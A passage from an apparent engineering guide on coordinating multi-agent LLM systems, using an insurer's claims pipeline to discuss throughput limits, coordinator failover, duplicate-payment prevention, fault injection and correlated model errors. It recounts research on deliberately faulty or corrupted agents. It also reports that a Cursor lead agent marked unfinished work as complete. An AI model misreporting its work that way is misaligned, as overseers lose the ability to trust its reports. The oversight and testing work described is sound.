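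Moonshot also limited the longest chain of steps rather than the total number. For each stage t of a run, it counted the coordinator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the coordinator assigns a claim in one step, the four workers take 2, 5, 6 and 12 steps, and the coordinator combines their results in one more step. The run has 27 steps, but only 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 are critical. Adding a fifth worker that repeats the policy check doesn't change the number of critical steps. Splitting the 12-step fraud check evenly between two workers reduces it to 8.

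This measure works well for detecting useless parallel work, but it can miss the bottleneck at the coordinator because it typically counts one coordinator step per stage, whether the coordinator receives four reports or a hundred. In the claims system, checking four reports takes 40 seconds and checking a hundred takes nearly 17 minutes. The insurer should therefore measure time as well as steps.

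On a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest speedup at the highest target. The best score also rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. On BrowseComp, which tests searching for obscure information, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. The coordinator could take only 15 steps on BrowseComp, but each subagent could take up to 100, so the swarm could search far more than the coordinator could alone.

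Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K2.6, in April 2026, raising the maximum from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot's help page *K2.6 Agent Swarm* still gives a speed advantage of about 4.5 times, so tripling the maximum number of subagents apparently did little for speed. The page also reports that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3% with about 40% fewer critical steps. Those scores are far below the ones in the K2.5 technical report, and the page doesn't explain the difference. The technical report is the better source because it describes how Moonshot ran the tests.

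Gao and colleagues also compared the average number of subagents running at once with the time saved by running them in parallel, and found that running more doesn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Coordinators wasted time when they repeated work or made subagents wait unnecessarily.

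### Current scale

The largest systems now run hundreds of subagents. Some avoid the coordinator's limit by moving much of its work into a program. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a script that starts the subagents, passes results between them and determines what runs next. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that intermediate results stay in the script's variables, so only the final answer enters the main agent's context.

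| System | Subagents at once | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system, June 2025 | Usually 3 to 5 | 200,000-token context |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Up to 100 | 1,500 steps |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Up to 300 | 4,000 steps |
| OpenAI's multi-agent service, late 2026 | 3 by default, no fixed maximum | No fixed limit on the total |
| Claude Code's dynamic workflows, late 2026 | 16 by default, up to 256 | 1,000 subagents per run |

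The defaults are a better guide to how many subagents are useful than the maximums, which show only what the software allows. OpenAI recommends three at once for most work. Claude Code's usual target is fewer than ten in a workflow, and it displays a warning above 25.

Large teams can be useful when the work splits into many similar parts. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The new version had about 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests, and the work took eleven days from the first change to the merge. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, so checking capacity grew with the number of workers. The tests also gave the agents an automatic way to find mistakes, which an insurer doesn't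 have for most claims.

### A load test

The insurer should measure its own limit before relying on the calculation. It can feed past claims into a test system that can't make payments, with 20 workers so that the coordinator reaches its limit first. It might start at 30 claims an hour and go up to 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100, with four hours at each rate. At each one, it should record:

- the number of claims finished per hour
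- how long results wait for the coordinator, including the slowest 5%
- how long each check takes
- the share of time the coordinator is busy, and how long workers wait for it
- the number of tokens in the coordinator's context
- how many of 40 planted errors the coordinator catches

At saturation, the number of claims finished per hour stops rising while the backlog keeps growing. If 100 claims arrive an hour and the coordinator can finish 90, the backlog grows by 10 an hour. A temporary backlog shrinks again, so the insurer should look at the backlog over the whole four hours.

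An agent can also reach its limit without a growing backlog. If it starts to handle several results in one step, it may keep up by reading each less carefully. The only sign might be that it catches fewer planted errors. Forty errors at each rate are too few to measure a small drop reliably, so the insurer should repeat the test before acting on a small drop.

| What the test shows | Likely cause | What to try first |
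|---|---|---|
| Finished results wait for the slowest worker | The coordinator waits for whole batches | Check each result as it arrives |
| The coordinator is nearly always busy and workers wait for it | Checks take too long | Move routine checks into code |
| Checks get slower as a run goes on | The context is filling up | Start a fresh context for each claim, and shorten reports |
| Output stops rising but the coordinator is often idle | A slow database, or a limit on calls to the model | Fix that component |
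| The coordinator keeps up but catches fewer errors | It reads less carefully | Accept fewer claims per hour |

If the coordinator waits for whole batches, the insurer should change that first, because doing so can raise output without weakening any check. With 13 workers, output would rise from 47 claims an hour to about 76.

The next remedy is to have code compare dates, confirm amounts and look for empty fields. If these checks take 4 of the coordinator's 10 seconds, moving them to code reduces s to 6 seconds. The coordinator can then serve 21 workers and finish up to 150 claims an hour, while still spending as much time as before on the questions that need judgement.

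The insurer could also combine small subtasks. If one worker prices the repair and confirms the policy, and another checks the documents and looks for fraud, each claim produces two results instead of four. The limit doubles to 180 claims an hour if checking each result still takes 10 seconds, though longer results may take more time. Each claim would take 260 seconds instead of 160, which few customers would notice. But the fraud check would no longer be independent of the document check.

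A second level of coordinators should come later, because it adds more handoffs. Shortening the remaining check should come last.

Even after these changes, the insurer shouldn't run the coordinator at its limit. With a 10-second check, a cap of 72 claims an hour keeps the coordinator working about 80% of the time and leaves some room for a busy morning. The insurer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, since either can change how long a check takes and how many errors it catches.

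## Limiting the damage when the coordinator fails

Even with a cap of 72 claims an hour, every claim depends on the coordinator. It may stop, for example because its server crashes or the model provider has an outage. It may also keep running with a wrong plan, for example if a change to its prompt makes it leave out the fraud check.

A stopped coordinator is easy to notice because no claims finish. An hour's stoppage delays 72 claims, which the insurer can process later. A coordinator whose plan wrongly omits the fraud check is harder to notice because it still finishes claims at the usual rate. If nobody notices the error for an eight-hour day, 576 claims are settled without that check.

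A spare coordinator protects the insurer against a stoppage but not against a wrong plan, because the spare would take over the same plan.

### How many failures start with the coordinator

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. In each, GPT-4o coordinated GPT-4 and GPT-4o workers. They ran the systems on seven benchmarks and classified the failures by hand, attributing 67.7% to the coordinator's planning or routing and 32.3% to the workers. The coordinator's share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%, where it often couldn't reconcile conflicting reports. It also lost track of what it had already done, and repeated steps or stopped too early.

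Chen and colleagues attributed a much smaller share of failures in their systems, 18% to 29%, to coordinators and planners, and roughly half to agents that browsed the web or edited code. The two research groups studied different systems and tasks and assigned blame differently, so neither group's result is a general rate.

Coordinator errors are hard to trace, even where they are a minority, because they tend to come early. A bad division of the work looks harmless until something that depends on it goes wrong. In Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator, decisive errors clustered in the first steps, when the orchestrator plans the task and assigns the parts. Chen and colleagues' search agent found the exact step for only 8% of errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third.

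Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures by type rather than by the agent responsible. With six expert annotators, they defined 14 types from a close study of 150 traces, then labelled more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The types include repeating finished steps, failing to recognize when to stop, and checking the result only superficially. A superficial check is especially risky after a wrong plan, because agents can complete every part correctly and still not deliver what the customer asked for.

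### Why hierarchies cope well with faulty workers

Although coordinators cause many failures, systems with an agent in charge hold up best when something goes wrong. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested the systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

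Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups whose agents all talked to one another, and 23.7% in chains that passed work in one direction. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, 9.2% and 12.1% for the two ways of adding errors, but still ranks them as the most resilient.

The faulty agent in both hierarchies was a worker, so the experiment measured how well a functioning coordinator catches a worker's mistakes. In two of the other systems, the damage was greater when the faulty agent gave out tasks than when it carried them out. In Camel, a two-agent system, programming scores were 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, they were 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Camel's assistant rarely recognised a bad instruction because its role was to follow instructions.

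Both findings can hold in the same system, because a coordinator's share of the failures can rise when it catches more of the workers' errors. Suppose the workers make 100 errors and the coordinator makes 40, which nobody checks. If the coordinator catches 80 of the workers' errors, 20 worker errors and 40 coordinator errors remain, so the coordinator causes 40 / 60 = 67% of failures. If it caught none, it would cause only 40 / 140 = 29%, but there would be 140 failures instead of 60.

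In a related explanation, Zhu and colleagues say that a coordinator handling workers' failures has more to reason about and so makes more mistakes itself. Their results also suggest that catching errors and planning are different abilities. In a separate test with 679 tasks, GPT-5, acting as coordinator, scored 93 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from worker errors but completed only 12% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 and completed 29%. Newer models probably plan better, but an insurer shouldn't infer good planning from a good record of catching workers' mistakes.

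The insurer should also expect less protection than Huang and colleagues measured. They attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a top agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. The claims coordinator gets one price and one fraud report, so it can't catch a plausible mistake by comparing answers.

### Structured handoffs

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) followed errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and school subjects. Each combination ran once as a simple chain and once with structured handoffs, where agents passed on their work in a fixed, validated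 format.

Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. The largest gain was 36.2 percentage points, for three copies of Claude on the programming questions, and the largest loss was 2.3 points.

The handoffs probably contributed little to that gain. The planner received only the question, so its first answer came before any handoff. The table compares that answer with the others.

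| Questions | Claude alone | Three Claudes, simple chain | Claude's first answer in structured chains | Three Claudes, structured chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 53.5% | 61.4% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Logic | 79.5% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| School subjects | 58.2% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 89.7% |

The first-answer figures are averages over the three combinations that began with Claude. On the programming questions, nearly all the improvement was present in the first answer. A likely explanation is that the planner's instructions or answer format made Claude work through the problem more carefully. This is a good reason to write clear assignments, but weak evidence that structured handoffs stop errors from spreading.

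Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. That is partly a result of the scoring, in which a failure counts as the planner's whenever its answer is wrong and the later agents don't correct it, even if all three agents would have got the question wrong independently. Later agents often corrected the planner's mistakes. When GPT-4o was the planner, it gave 213 wrong first answers in 526 attempts at the school questions, but the finished chains gave at most 84 wrong answers, so later agents corrected at least 129 of the 213.

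They could do this because they had the original question as well as the planner's answer. A claims worker that gets only "price a new door" can't tell that the customer reported a scratch. The insurer should add the customer's own description and the purpose of the subtask to the fixed fields in each handoff. The worker also needs a field for objections, and ordinary code should send those objections to a reviewer so that the coordinator can't ignore them.

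Huang and colleagues tested a similar permission to object by telling each agent to challenge the messages it received. In a three-agent programming system, a faulty coder reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling agents to challenge messages raised it to 70.7%. Adding an inspector that checked and corrected every message raised it to 75.0%. The faulty agent was again a worker, so the result doesn't show how often agents would challenge a coordinator.

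### A final check against the original request

Something other than the coordinator should check the finished claim against what the customer asked for, rather than against the coordinator's summary, which may contain the same misunderstanding as the plan.

Cemri and colleagues tried such a check in ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. Checking the program against the high-level goal of the task raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also recommends checks before agents finalise an answer. In its 3,211 failed runs, agents' failure to recover from errors or reach a sound consensus was a bigger problem than mistakes in the first round.

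For a door claim, ordinary code can do much of the final check:

- The plan included all four required subtasks, and each has a report.
- Every report has the same claim number as the customer's request.
- The payment matches the price in the pricing report and is within the policy limit.
- No fraud warning or worker's objection is still open.

Code can't determine whether the pricing worker priced the damage that the customer described. A separate model can compare the customer's description and photographs with the proposed payment, without seeing the coordinator's reasoning. It should be able to hold the claim for a person to review but not change the result. In Barrak's study, Claude as critic corrected about 30 of every 1,000 answers and spoiled 19, while GPT-4o corrected about 52 and spoiled nine. If the checker can only hold claims, its mistakes take a few minutes of a reviewer's time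 instead of causing a wrong payment.

The insurer also needs an alarm for faults that affect many claims. If 5% of claims normally produce a fraud warning, the chance of seeing none in 100 claims is 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%, so code can reasonably pause payments when that happens. At 72 claims an hour, 100 claims take 83 minutes. The alarm is therefore too slow to be the only protection, but it would reveal a fraud worker that runs and finds nothing.

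Repeated steps can also signal that the plan is wrong, but the worker may be at fault instead. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) assigns fault by what the coordinator does after an error. The coordinator is at fault if it keeps sending essentially the same order, and the worker is at fault if it still returns bad results after the coordinator tries sensible alternatives. The insurer could pause a claim after three nearly identical orders and send it to a person with the error messages attached.

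### Checkpoints and rollback

When a check finds a wrong plan, the insurer has to decide how much of the work to discard. A checkpoint is a copy of a task's state, saved when the work seemed sound. Rollback means returning to that copy and continuing from there.

A door claim takes so little time that starting again is simplest. A collision claim with 100 subtasks needs checkpoints after a handler confirms the vehicles and people involved, after the coordinator makes the plan, and before any payment. The system should also record which facts each subtask relied on. If the coordinator linked the foreign lorry to the wrong policy and 12 subtasks used that policy, the insurer can correct the link and repeat only those 12.

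Two precautions make rollback safer. The coordinator should restart with a fresh context, because it may repeat the mistake if it reads its old notes. And if nobody can tell when the error began, the insurer should go back to the customer's request, since the checkpoint after planning may already contain the error. This uncertainty will probably be common in long claims, given how rarely Chen and colleagues' method located early errors.

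Rollback restores the insurer's records but can't recall an email or recover money. That is another reason for the one-day hold on payments up to €2,500. The insurer can cancel a mistaken payment during the hold, but afterwards it depends on the garage to return the money.

### Taking over from a stopped coordinator

Different measures limit the damage when the coordinator stops working. *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that coordination infrastructure be at least as reliable as the agents it coordinates. It warns against a single coordinator that keeps its state in memory, because a crash would erase the context of every task at once.

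The insurer should begin by saving the state of each claim in a database after every step. This state includes the plan, the assignments, the reports received and any payment requested. If the coordinator crashes with three of the four reports in, its replacement needs only the missing one. The coordinator must record that it intends to pay before it sends the payment request. If it sent the request first and crashed before saving, there would be a payment with no record of it.

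Next, the insurer needs a standby, a second coordinator that can read the same database and take over. A monitor triggers the takeover, typically after the active coordinator misses several regular signals. These signals should depend on progress with claims, because a harness can keep reporting that it is running while the model call inside it hangs. AWS recommends health checks so that a fallback can start without waiting for a task to time out. It also recommends workers that can finish their current subtasks during a short interruption.

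However, the coordinator may still be running when its signal goes missing. It may only be slow or cut off from the monitor. The table shows what can happen to a claim for a scraped bumper if a standby takes over too soon.

| Time | Coordinator A | Coordinator B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Has all four reports and asks its model for a decision | Standing by |
| 10:00:10 | Loses contact with the monitor but keeps running | Standing by |
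| 10:00:40 | Still waiting for the model | Takes over, and finds no payment in the database |
| 10:00:55 | Requests €1,240 and records the payment | Waiting for its own model |
| 10:01:05 | Finished | Requests €1,310 and records the payment |

The garage receives €2,550. The insurer has two conflicting records of the same claim, or only B's record of €1,310 if it overwrote A's. The amounts differ because a language model can give different answers from the same file, so a filter for identical payments would miss the duplicate.

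Engineers prevent this with leader election, a procedure for choosing one coordinator to lead. It often uses a lease, which is permission to lead for a limited time. The insurer could run a small lease service on three machines and require two of them to agree to each lease. Any two pairs share at least one machine, which won't approve a second leader while a lease is running. The service also keeps working if one machine fails.

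Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds and the leader, A, renews it every 10 seconds. If A crashes or loses contact with the lease service, its lease runs out within 30 seconds and a standby, B, can become leader. A should stop issuing orders a few seconds before its lease expires, to allow for differences between clocks.

A lease alone doesn't stop a former leader from sending orders. Coordinator A could confirm that it is leader, wait 50 seconds for its model to respond, and then send a payment request without noticing that its lease has expired. Each new lease therefore needs a higher number than the last, and every order must include the sender's lease number. If A had lease 41 and its replacement, B, has lease 42, the payment system, the claims database and the workers reject any order numbered 41. They can do this only if they already know about lease 42, so B must register its number with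 all of them before it starts work.

The number stops A from paying after B takes over, but it doesn't stop B from repeating a payment that A made just before crashing. To prevent that, each payment needs a fixed identifier based on the claim, such as "claim 20731, repair payment 1". If the payment system receives the same identifier twice, it returns the result of the first request and sends no more money. The identifier mustn't include the amount, or requests for €1,240 and €1,310 would count as separate payments even if both were for the same repair payment.

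Some insurance claims will crash any coordinator that processes them, perhaps because a file is damaged. A standby that picks up such a claim will crash too, and so will the next standby. The insurer should send a claim to a person after two failed attempts.

### How much downtime a standby prevents

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a coordinator that works 99% of the time is unavailable for 7.2 hours a month. At 72 claims an hour, that delays about 520 claims.

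If two coordinators are each down 1% of the time, fail independently, and switching is instant and always works, claims stop only when both are down. That happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 4.3 minutes a month.

Two coordinators rarely fail independently, though. They may use the same model provider, database, network or faulty prompt. If q is the share of time that one coordinator is down and β is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause, the pair is unavailable for a share of time equal to

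βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or 46.7 minutes a month.

| Coordinators | Shared downtime | Unavailable per 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 7.2 hours |
| Two | None | 4.3 minutes |
| Two | 10% | 46.7 minutes |
| Three | 10% | 43.2 minutes |

Shared failures account for 43.2 of the 46.7 minutes. A third coordinator would save only 3.5 minutes, while halving the shared fraction would save about 21. The insurer should therefore look for shared causes before it adds more coordinators. It could run the standby in another data centre, keep it on the previous version of the prompt for a day after each change, or give it access to a second model provider.

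Switching also takes time. Suppose the 7.2 hours consist of 12 failures of 36 minutes each. If the lease takes 30 seconds to expire and B takes 15 seconds to load the open claims, 12 takeovers add nine minutes of downtime. If one takeover in 20 fails, the expected extra downtime is about 5% of 7.2 hours, or 22 minutes. A simple switch that the insurer tests often may therefore reduce downtime more than a third coordinator would.

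### Why copies are poor backups against bad judgement

The downtime calculation doesn't apply to wrong decisions. A copy of the coordinator with the same model, prompt and file will tend to make the same mistake, and the copy wouldn't take over anyway because the coordinator is still running.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite, compared different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

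Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture made more similar mistakes. One pair of closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, so they may be less likely to catch one another's errors.

Suppose two models both decide the same 100 claims wrongly. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, comparing their decisions would expose 40 of the errors. At 97% agreement, it would expose only three. The comparison would also expose errors that only one model makes, which is the main benefit of a second opinion. These percentages are only a rough guide, because claims allow many more possible answers than a multiple-choice question.

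A model that grades another's work has a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models' answers as the standard for judging the others. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

The insurer should use a model from another developer for the final check if it performs well enough in tests on claims with known outcomes. Gathering different evidence will often help more, because a call to the garage or a query to the industry's database of past claims can contradict both models.

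### Killing, delaying and corrupting the coordinator

The insurer can't know whether these protections work until it deliberately causes the failures they are meant to handle, a practice called fault injection. AWS notes that organisations often have fallbacks they have never tested, and discover the gaps during a real incident. The insurer should run the tests on past claims, using a copy of the payment system that can't send money.

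| Fault | How to cause it | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| Kill before assignment | Stop the coordinator after it saves the plan | The standby continues from the saved plan |
| Kill during the work | Stop it when two of four reports are in | Both reports survive, and the claim finishes |
| Kill around a payment | Stop it after the payment request but before it records the answer | Exactly one payment, and a correct record |
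| Delay | Freeze it for 60 seconds during a model call, then let it continue | The payment system and database reject its old orders |
| Isolate | Cut its connection to the lease service but not to the payment system | It stops issuing orders, and only the standby pays |
| Corrupt the plan | Remove the fraud check | Code holds the claim before payment |
| Corrupt a handoff | Replace "scratched door" with "crushed door" | The worker objects, or the final check holds the claim |
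| Corrupt the saved state | Mark an open fraud warning as settled | The final check finds the conflict with the worker's own report |

The insurer should kill the coordinator at many different moments, because a double payment may occur only if the crash falls within a particular fraction of a second. If 100 kills produce no double payments, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 / n, where n is the number of kills). After 1,000 kills without one, the limit is about 0.3%. Using stored worker reports reduces the computation these runs need, because only the coordinator has to run.

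The corrupted plans should look reasonable, because Huang and colleagues found that valid code that did the wrong thing harmed the systems more than code with obvious syntax errors. A plan that asks the fraud worker to check only claims above €2,000 is therefore a better test than a nonsensical one. The insurer could run 40 claims with each kind of corruption and count how many reach payment. It should also leave one corrupted plan active until an alarm goes off, and count how many claims the coordinator finishes before then.

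When the coordinator is killed or delayed, the insurer should accept no double payments or lost claims, since ordinary software can prevent both. No check will catch every corrupted plan, so the insurer has to set a limit based on the likely loss. If the alarm takes 83 minutes, about 100 claims of up to €2,500 each can go through, putting as much as €250,000 at risk. An hourly cap on total payments, enforced by the payment system, would reduce that amount whatever the cause of the error.

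Reid and colleagues recommend retesting any agent after a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole system behaves. The insurer should therefore repeat the corruption tests whenever the coordinator, a worker or the final checker gets a new model. It should repeat the kill and delay tests after any change to the harness, the database or the payment system, and on a regular schedule in between.

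## Choosing a way to distribute coordination

A coordinator that recovers from every crash can still finish only 90 claims an hour. If the insurer expects 250, it has to divide the coordinator's work, using levels of coordinators, a shared task queue, a message bus, a shared store or bidding. Each design moves only some of the coordinator's functions (making decisions, passing information, keeping the record, holding authority), so the insurer first needs to know which function is slowing the coordinator down.

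Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns recommends starting with a coordinator and subagents for most uses, because this arrangement handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead. It advises teams to change the arrangement only once they see where it works poorly. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this, but the advice is easy to follow. An insurer that has run one coordinator for a few months has traces and load tests that show where the system spends its time.

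### Levels of coordinators

The simplest way to add capacity is to copy the whole group. Three groups of 13 workers, each under its own coordinator, can finish 3 × 90 = 270 claims an hour. A top coordinator sends each claim to a group. The group's coordinator splits the claim, checks the four reports and sends up one recommendation, which the top coordinator checks in turn. At 10 seconds per claim, the top coordinator works for

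270 × 10 = 2,700 seconds an hour

so it is busy 75% of the time. A fourth group would bring 360 claims and 3,600 seconds of work, which saturates it. These are maximum rates. If the insurer caps each group at 72 claims an hour, four groups send up 288 claims and keep the top coordinator 80% busy, which is about as busy as it should get.

A third level wouldn't raise the limit of 360 claims an hour, because the top coordinator would still spend 10 seconds on every claim. Extra levels help only if the top coordinator checks fewer claims. If it checked one in five, it could serve 20 groups.

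Human reviewers reach their limit sooner. Reviewing 10% of 270 claims an hour means 27 reviews, and one person can do only 20 carefully. The insurer would need a second reviewer before it needed a fourth group.

In this design, decisions about each claim move down to the group coordinators. The top coordinator sees one recommendation instead of four reports, so a fraud warning reaches the top only if two successive summaries include it. Each coordinator also keeps its own log, so explaining a wrong payment requires more than the top coordinator's log.

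Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, arrived at levels of agents by trial and error. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how the company's agents wrote a web browser from scratch. At one stage, a single lead agent planned the work, started workers, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and report unfinished work as complete. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once.

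In the final design, a root planner creates tasks but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers pick up the tasks, and each sends a single report to the planner that requested the work. The report includes the result, concerns and departures from the plan.

This system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Cursor had earlier had one agent check and merge all the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error and interfere with each other's work. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, and suggests that an agent could fix the errors in a snapshot of the code before each release.

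An insurer can't copy that last decision, because a wrong payment leaves its account within a day, whereas nobody depends on a half-finished browser. The browser is also weak evidence of quality. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works".

### A shared task queue

With a queue, nobody assigns work. A door claim would go through these steps:

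1. Ordinary code adds the four standard subtasks to the queue.
2. A free worker asks for a task. The queue marks it as taken in the same operation, so two workers can't get the same one.
3. The worker has 300 seconds. If it crashes, the time runs out and the queue offers the task to another worker.
4. The worker saves its report and marks the task as done.
5. Once all four reports are in, the queue releases a fifth task, which is to check and combine them.

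Moving only the assignment of work may save less time than the insurer hopes, because the coordinator still spends 40 seconds checking each claim.

To remove that limit, the insurer has to let any agent take the checking task, provided it didn't write one of the reports. Each claim needs 480 seconds of work and 40 of checking. If the 39 workers and three group coordinators form one pool, they can finish at most

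42 × 3,600 / 520 = 290 claims an hour

The three separate groups could finish 270 claims if arrivals were perfectly regular, but only about 228 with irregular arrivals, because some workers wait for their own coordinator while another group's is idle. A shared pool of coordinators reduces this waste, but no agent follows a claim from beginning to end. That is acceptable for a claim for a damaged door but risky for a nine-vehicle collision.

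Queues work badly when agents have to manage the locks themselves. Before it had planners, Cursor gave all its agents equal status and one shared file, in which they looked up what others were doing and recorded their own tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. (The follow-up article gives one to three.)

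Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes instead, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Separating planners from workers solved most of these problems. Lin gives no controlled comparison, and Cursor changed models and prompts along the way, so the locks may not account for all the slowdown.

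Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports better results from a similarly ambitious project with a simpler set-up, which used 16 agents and no coordinator. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after it to a shared Git repository, which tracks every version of a project's files. If two agents chose the same task, Git made the second one pick another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, at a cost of just under $20,000.

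The outcomes probably differed because Carlini's agents each locked one task, while Cursor's all competed for one file. Carlini also had test suites that broke the work into hundreds of separate failures. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large job, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and only a random selection with the new one, so that each agent hit different bugs.

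The insurer should therefore have the queue software handle the locks and give each worker the oldest task it is qualified for. If workers choose their own tasks, they may settle easy claims, such as scratched bumpers, and leave a serious collision waiting. The queue records who took each task, when, and with what result. It doesn't record why the work was divided that way, but when the tasks come from a fixed list, that list explains the division.

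### A message bus

On a message bus, agents publish events under named topics, and a router delivers each event to the agents that subscribe to that topic. When a claim arrives, the intake software publishes "claim received", and the four workers start because they subscribe to it. If the documents worker finds that the estimate is older than the accident, it publishes "date conflict". The fraud worker receives this event and reviews the claim again, although no one planned that step.

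The coordinator no longer has to pass information on, and the insurer can add an agent without changing the others. For example, the insurer could later track which garages send faulty estimates by adding an agent that subscribes to "date conflict". Anthropic's own example is a security desk, where nobody can predict which alerts will come in or which investigations they will need.

The router is the new bottleneck. It is usually fast, but if it drops an event or sends it to the wrong agent, no error appears. Suppose each claim produces five events, one for its arrival and one for each of its four reports. At 270 claims an hour that is 1,350 events, and a router that loses one in a thousand would leave one or two claims an hour waiting forever. The insurer needs a timer that sends a claim to a handler if its four reports haven't all arrived within ten minutes. It also needs ordinary code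 to detect when the fourth report has arrived, because no subscriber is responsible for the claim as a whole.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, shows how to make delivery dependable. Its system saves each incoming event in a queue that survives a restart, gives the event an identifier so that software can discard duplicates, and retries failed deliveries after longer and longer waits. An event counts as delivered only when the agent has finished the turn in which it read the event.

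A bus can keep a complete log of events, but the log becomes hard to follow when one alert triggers a cascade across five agents. Each event should carry the claim number and the identifier of the event that prompted it. Even then, the log shows only what agents published. If the fraud worker reads "date conflict" and does nothing, the log won't record that decision.

### A shared store

A shared store is the modern form of the blackboard. Agents read it, decide what to do, and write their findings back. In a collision claim, the worker reading the police report might write that the lorry was parked. The worker assessing liability would see this at once and drop its theory that the lorry changed lanes. In a centralised system, that detail would have to go through the coordinator first.

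The store takes over passing information between agents and much of the record-keeping. If agents can add entries but not overwrite them, it holds every finding and correction in order. Overwriting leaves only the latest version, which can't be used to reconstruct a mistake.

Two research groups have tested blackboards for language models under controlled conditions, and both kept some central control. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a main agent to get help with questions whose answers lay in a large collection of files. Each helper agent knew one part of the collection. In one version, the main agent assigned each request to specific helpers. In the other, it posted requests on a blackboard, and helpers answered if they had something relevant.

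The blackboard outperformed the best alternative with all four models, by 13% to 57% in relative terms but only 2 to 4.5 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 24.0% to 28.5%. In a sample of 50 questions, the blackboard cost about 1.8 times as much as assignment by name. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because the main agent could take only ten actions and a single post reached every helper. The result is most relevant where a coordinator can't identify which agent holds which information. It is less relevant to the claims system, where the coordinator can already identify the agent that prices repairs.

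In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) describe a system in which a control unit, itself a language model, reads the blackboard and chooses which agents act next. When they removed the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond, accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point on three sets of questions, but token use rose to between three and four and a half times its previous level. The control unit therefore saved money without improving the answers, at least with the 2024 models they tested.

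Their system also had a "cleaner" agent that deleted redundant messages. When it only marked them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on all three sets. Deleting messages helps the agents but destroys evidence, so an insurer that wants a cleaner should have it hide messages from the agents but keep them in the log.

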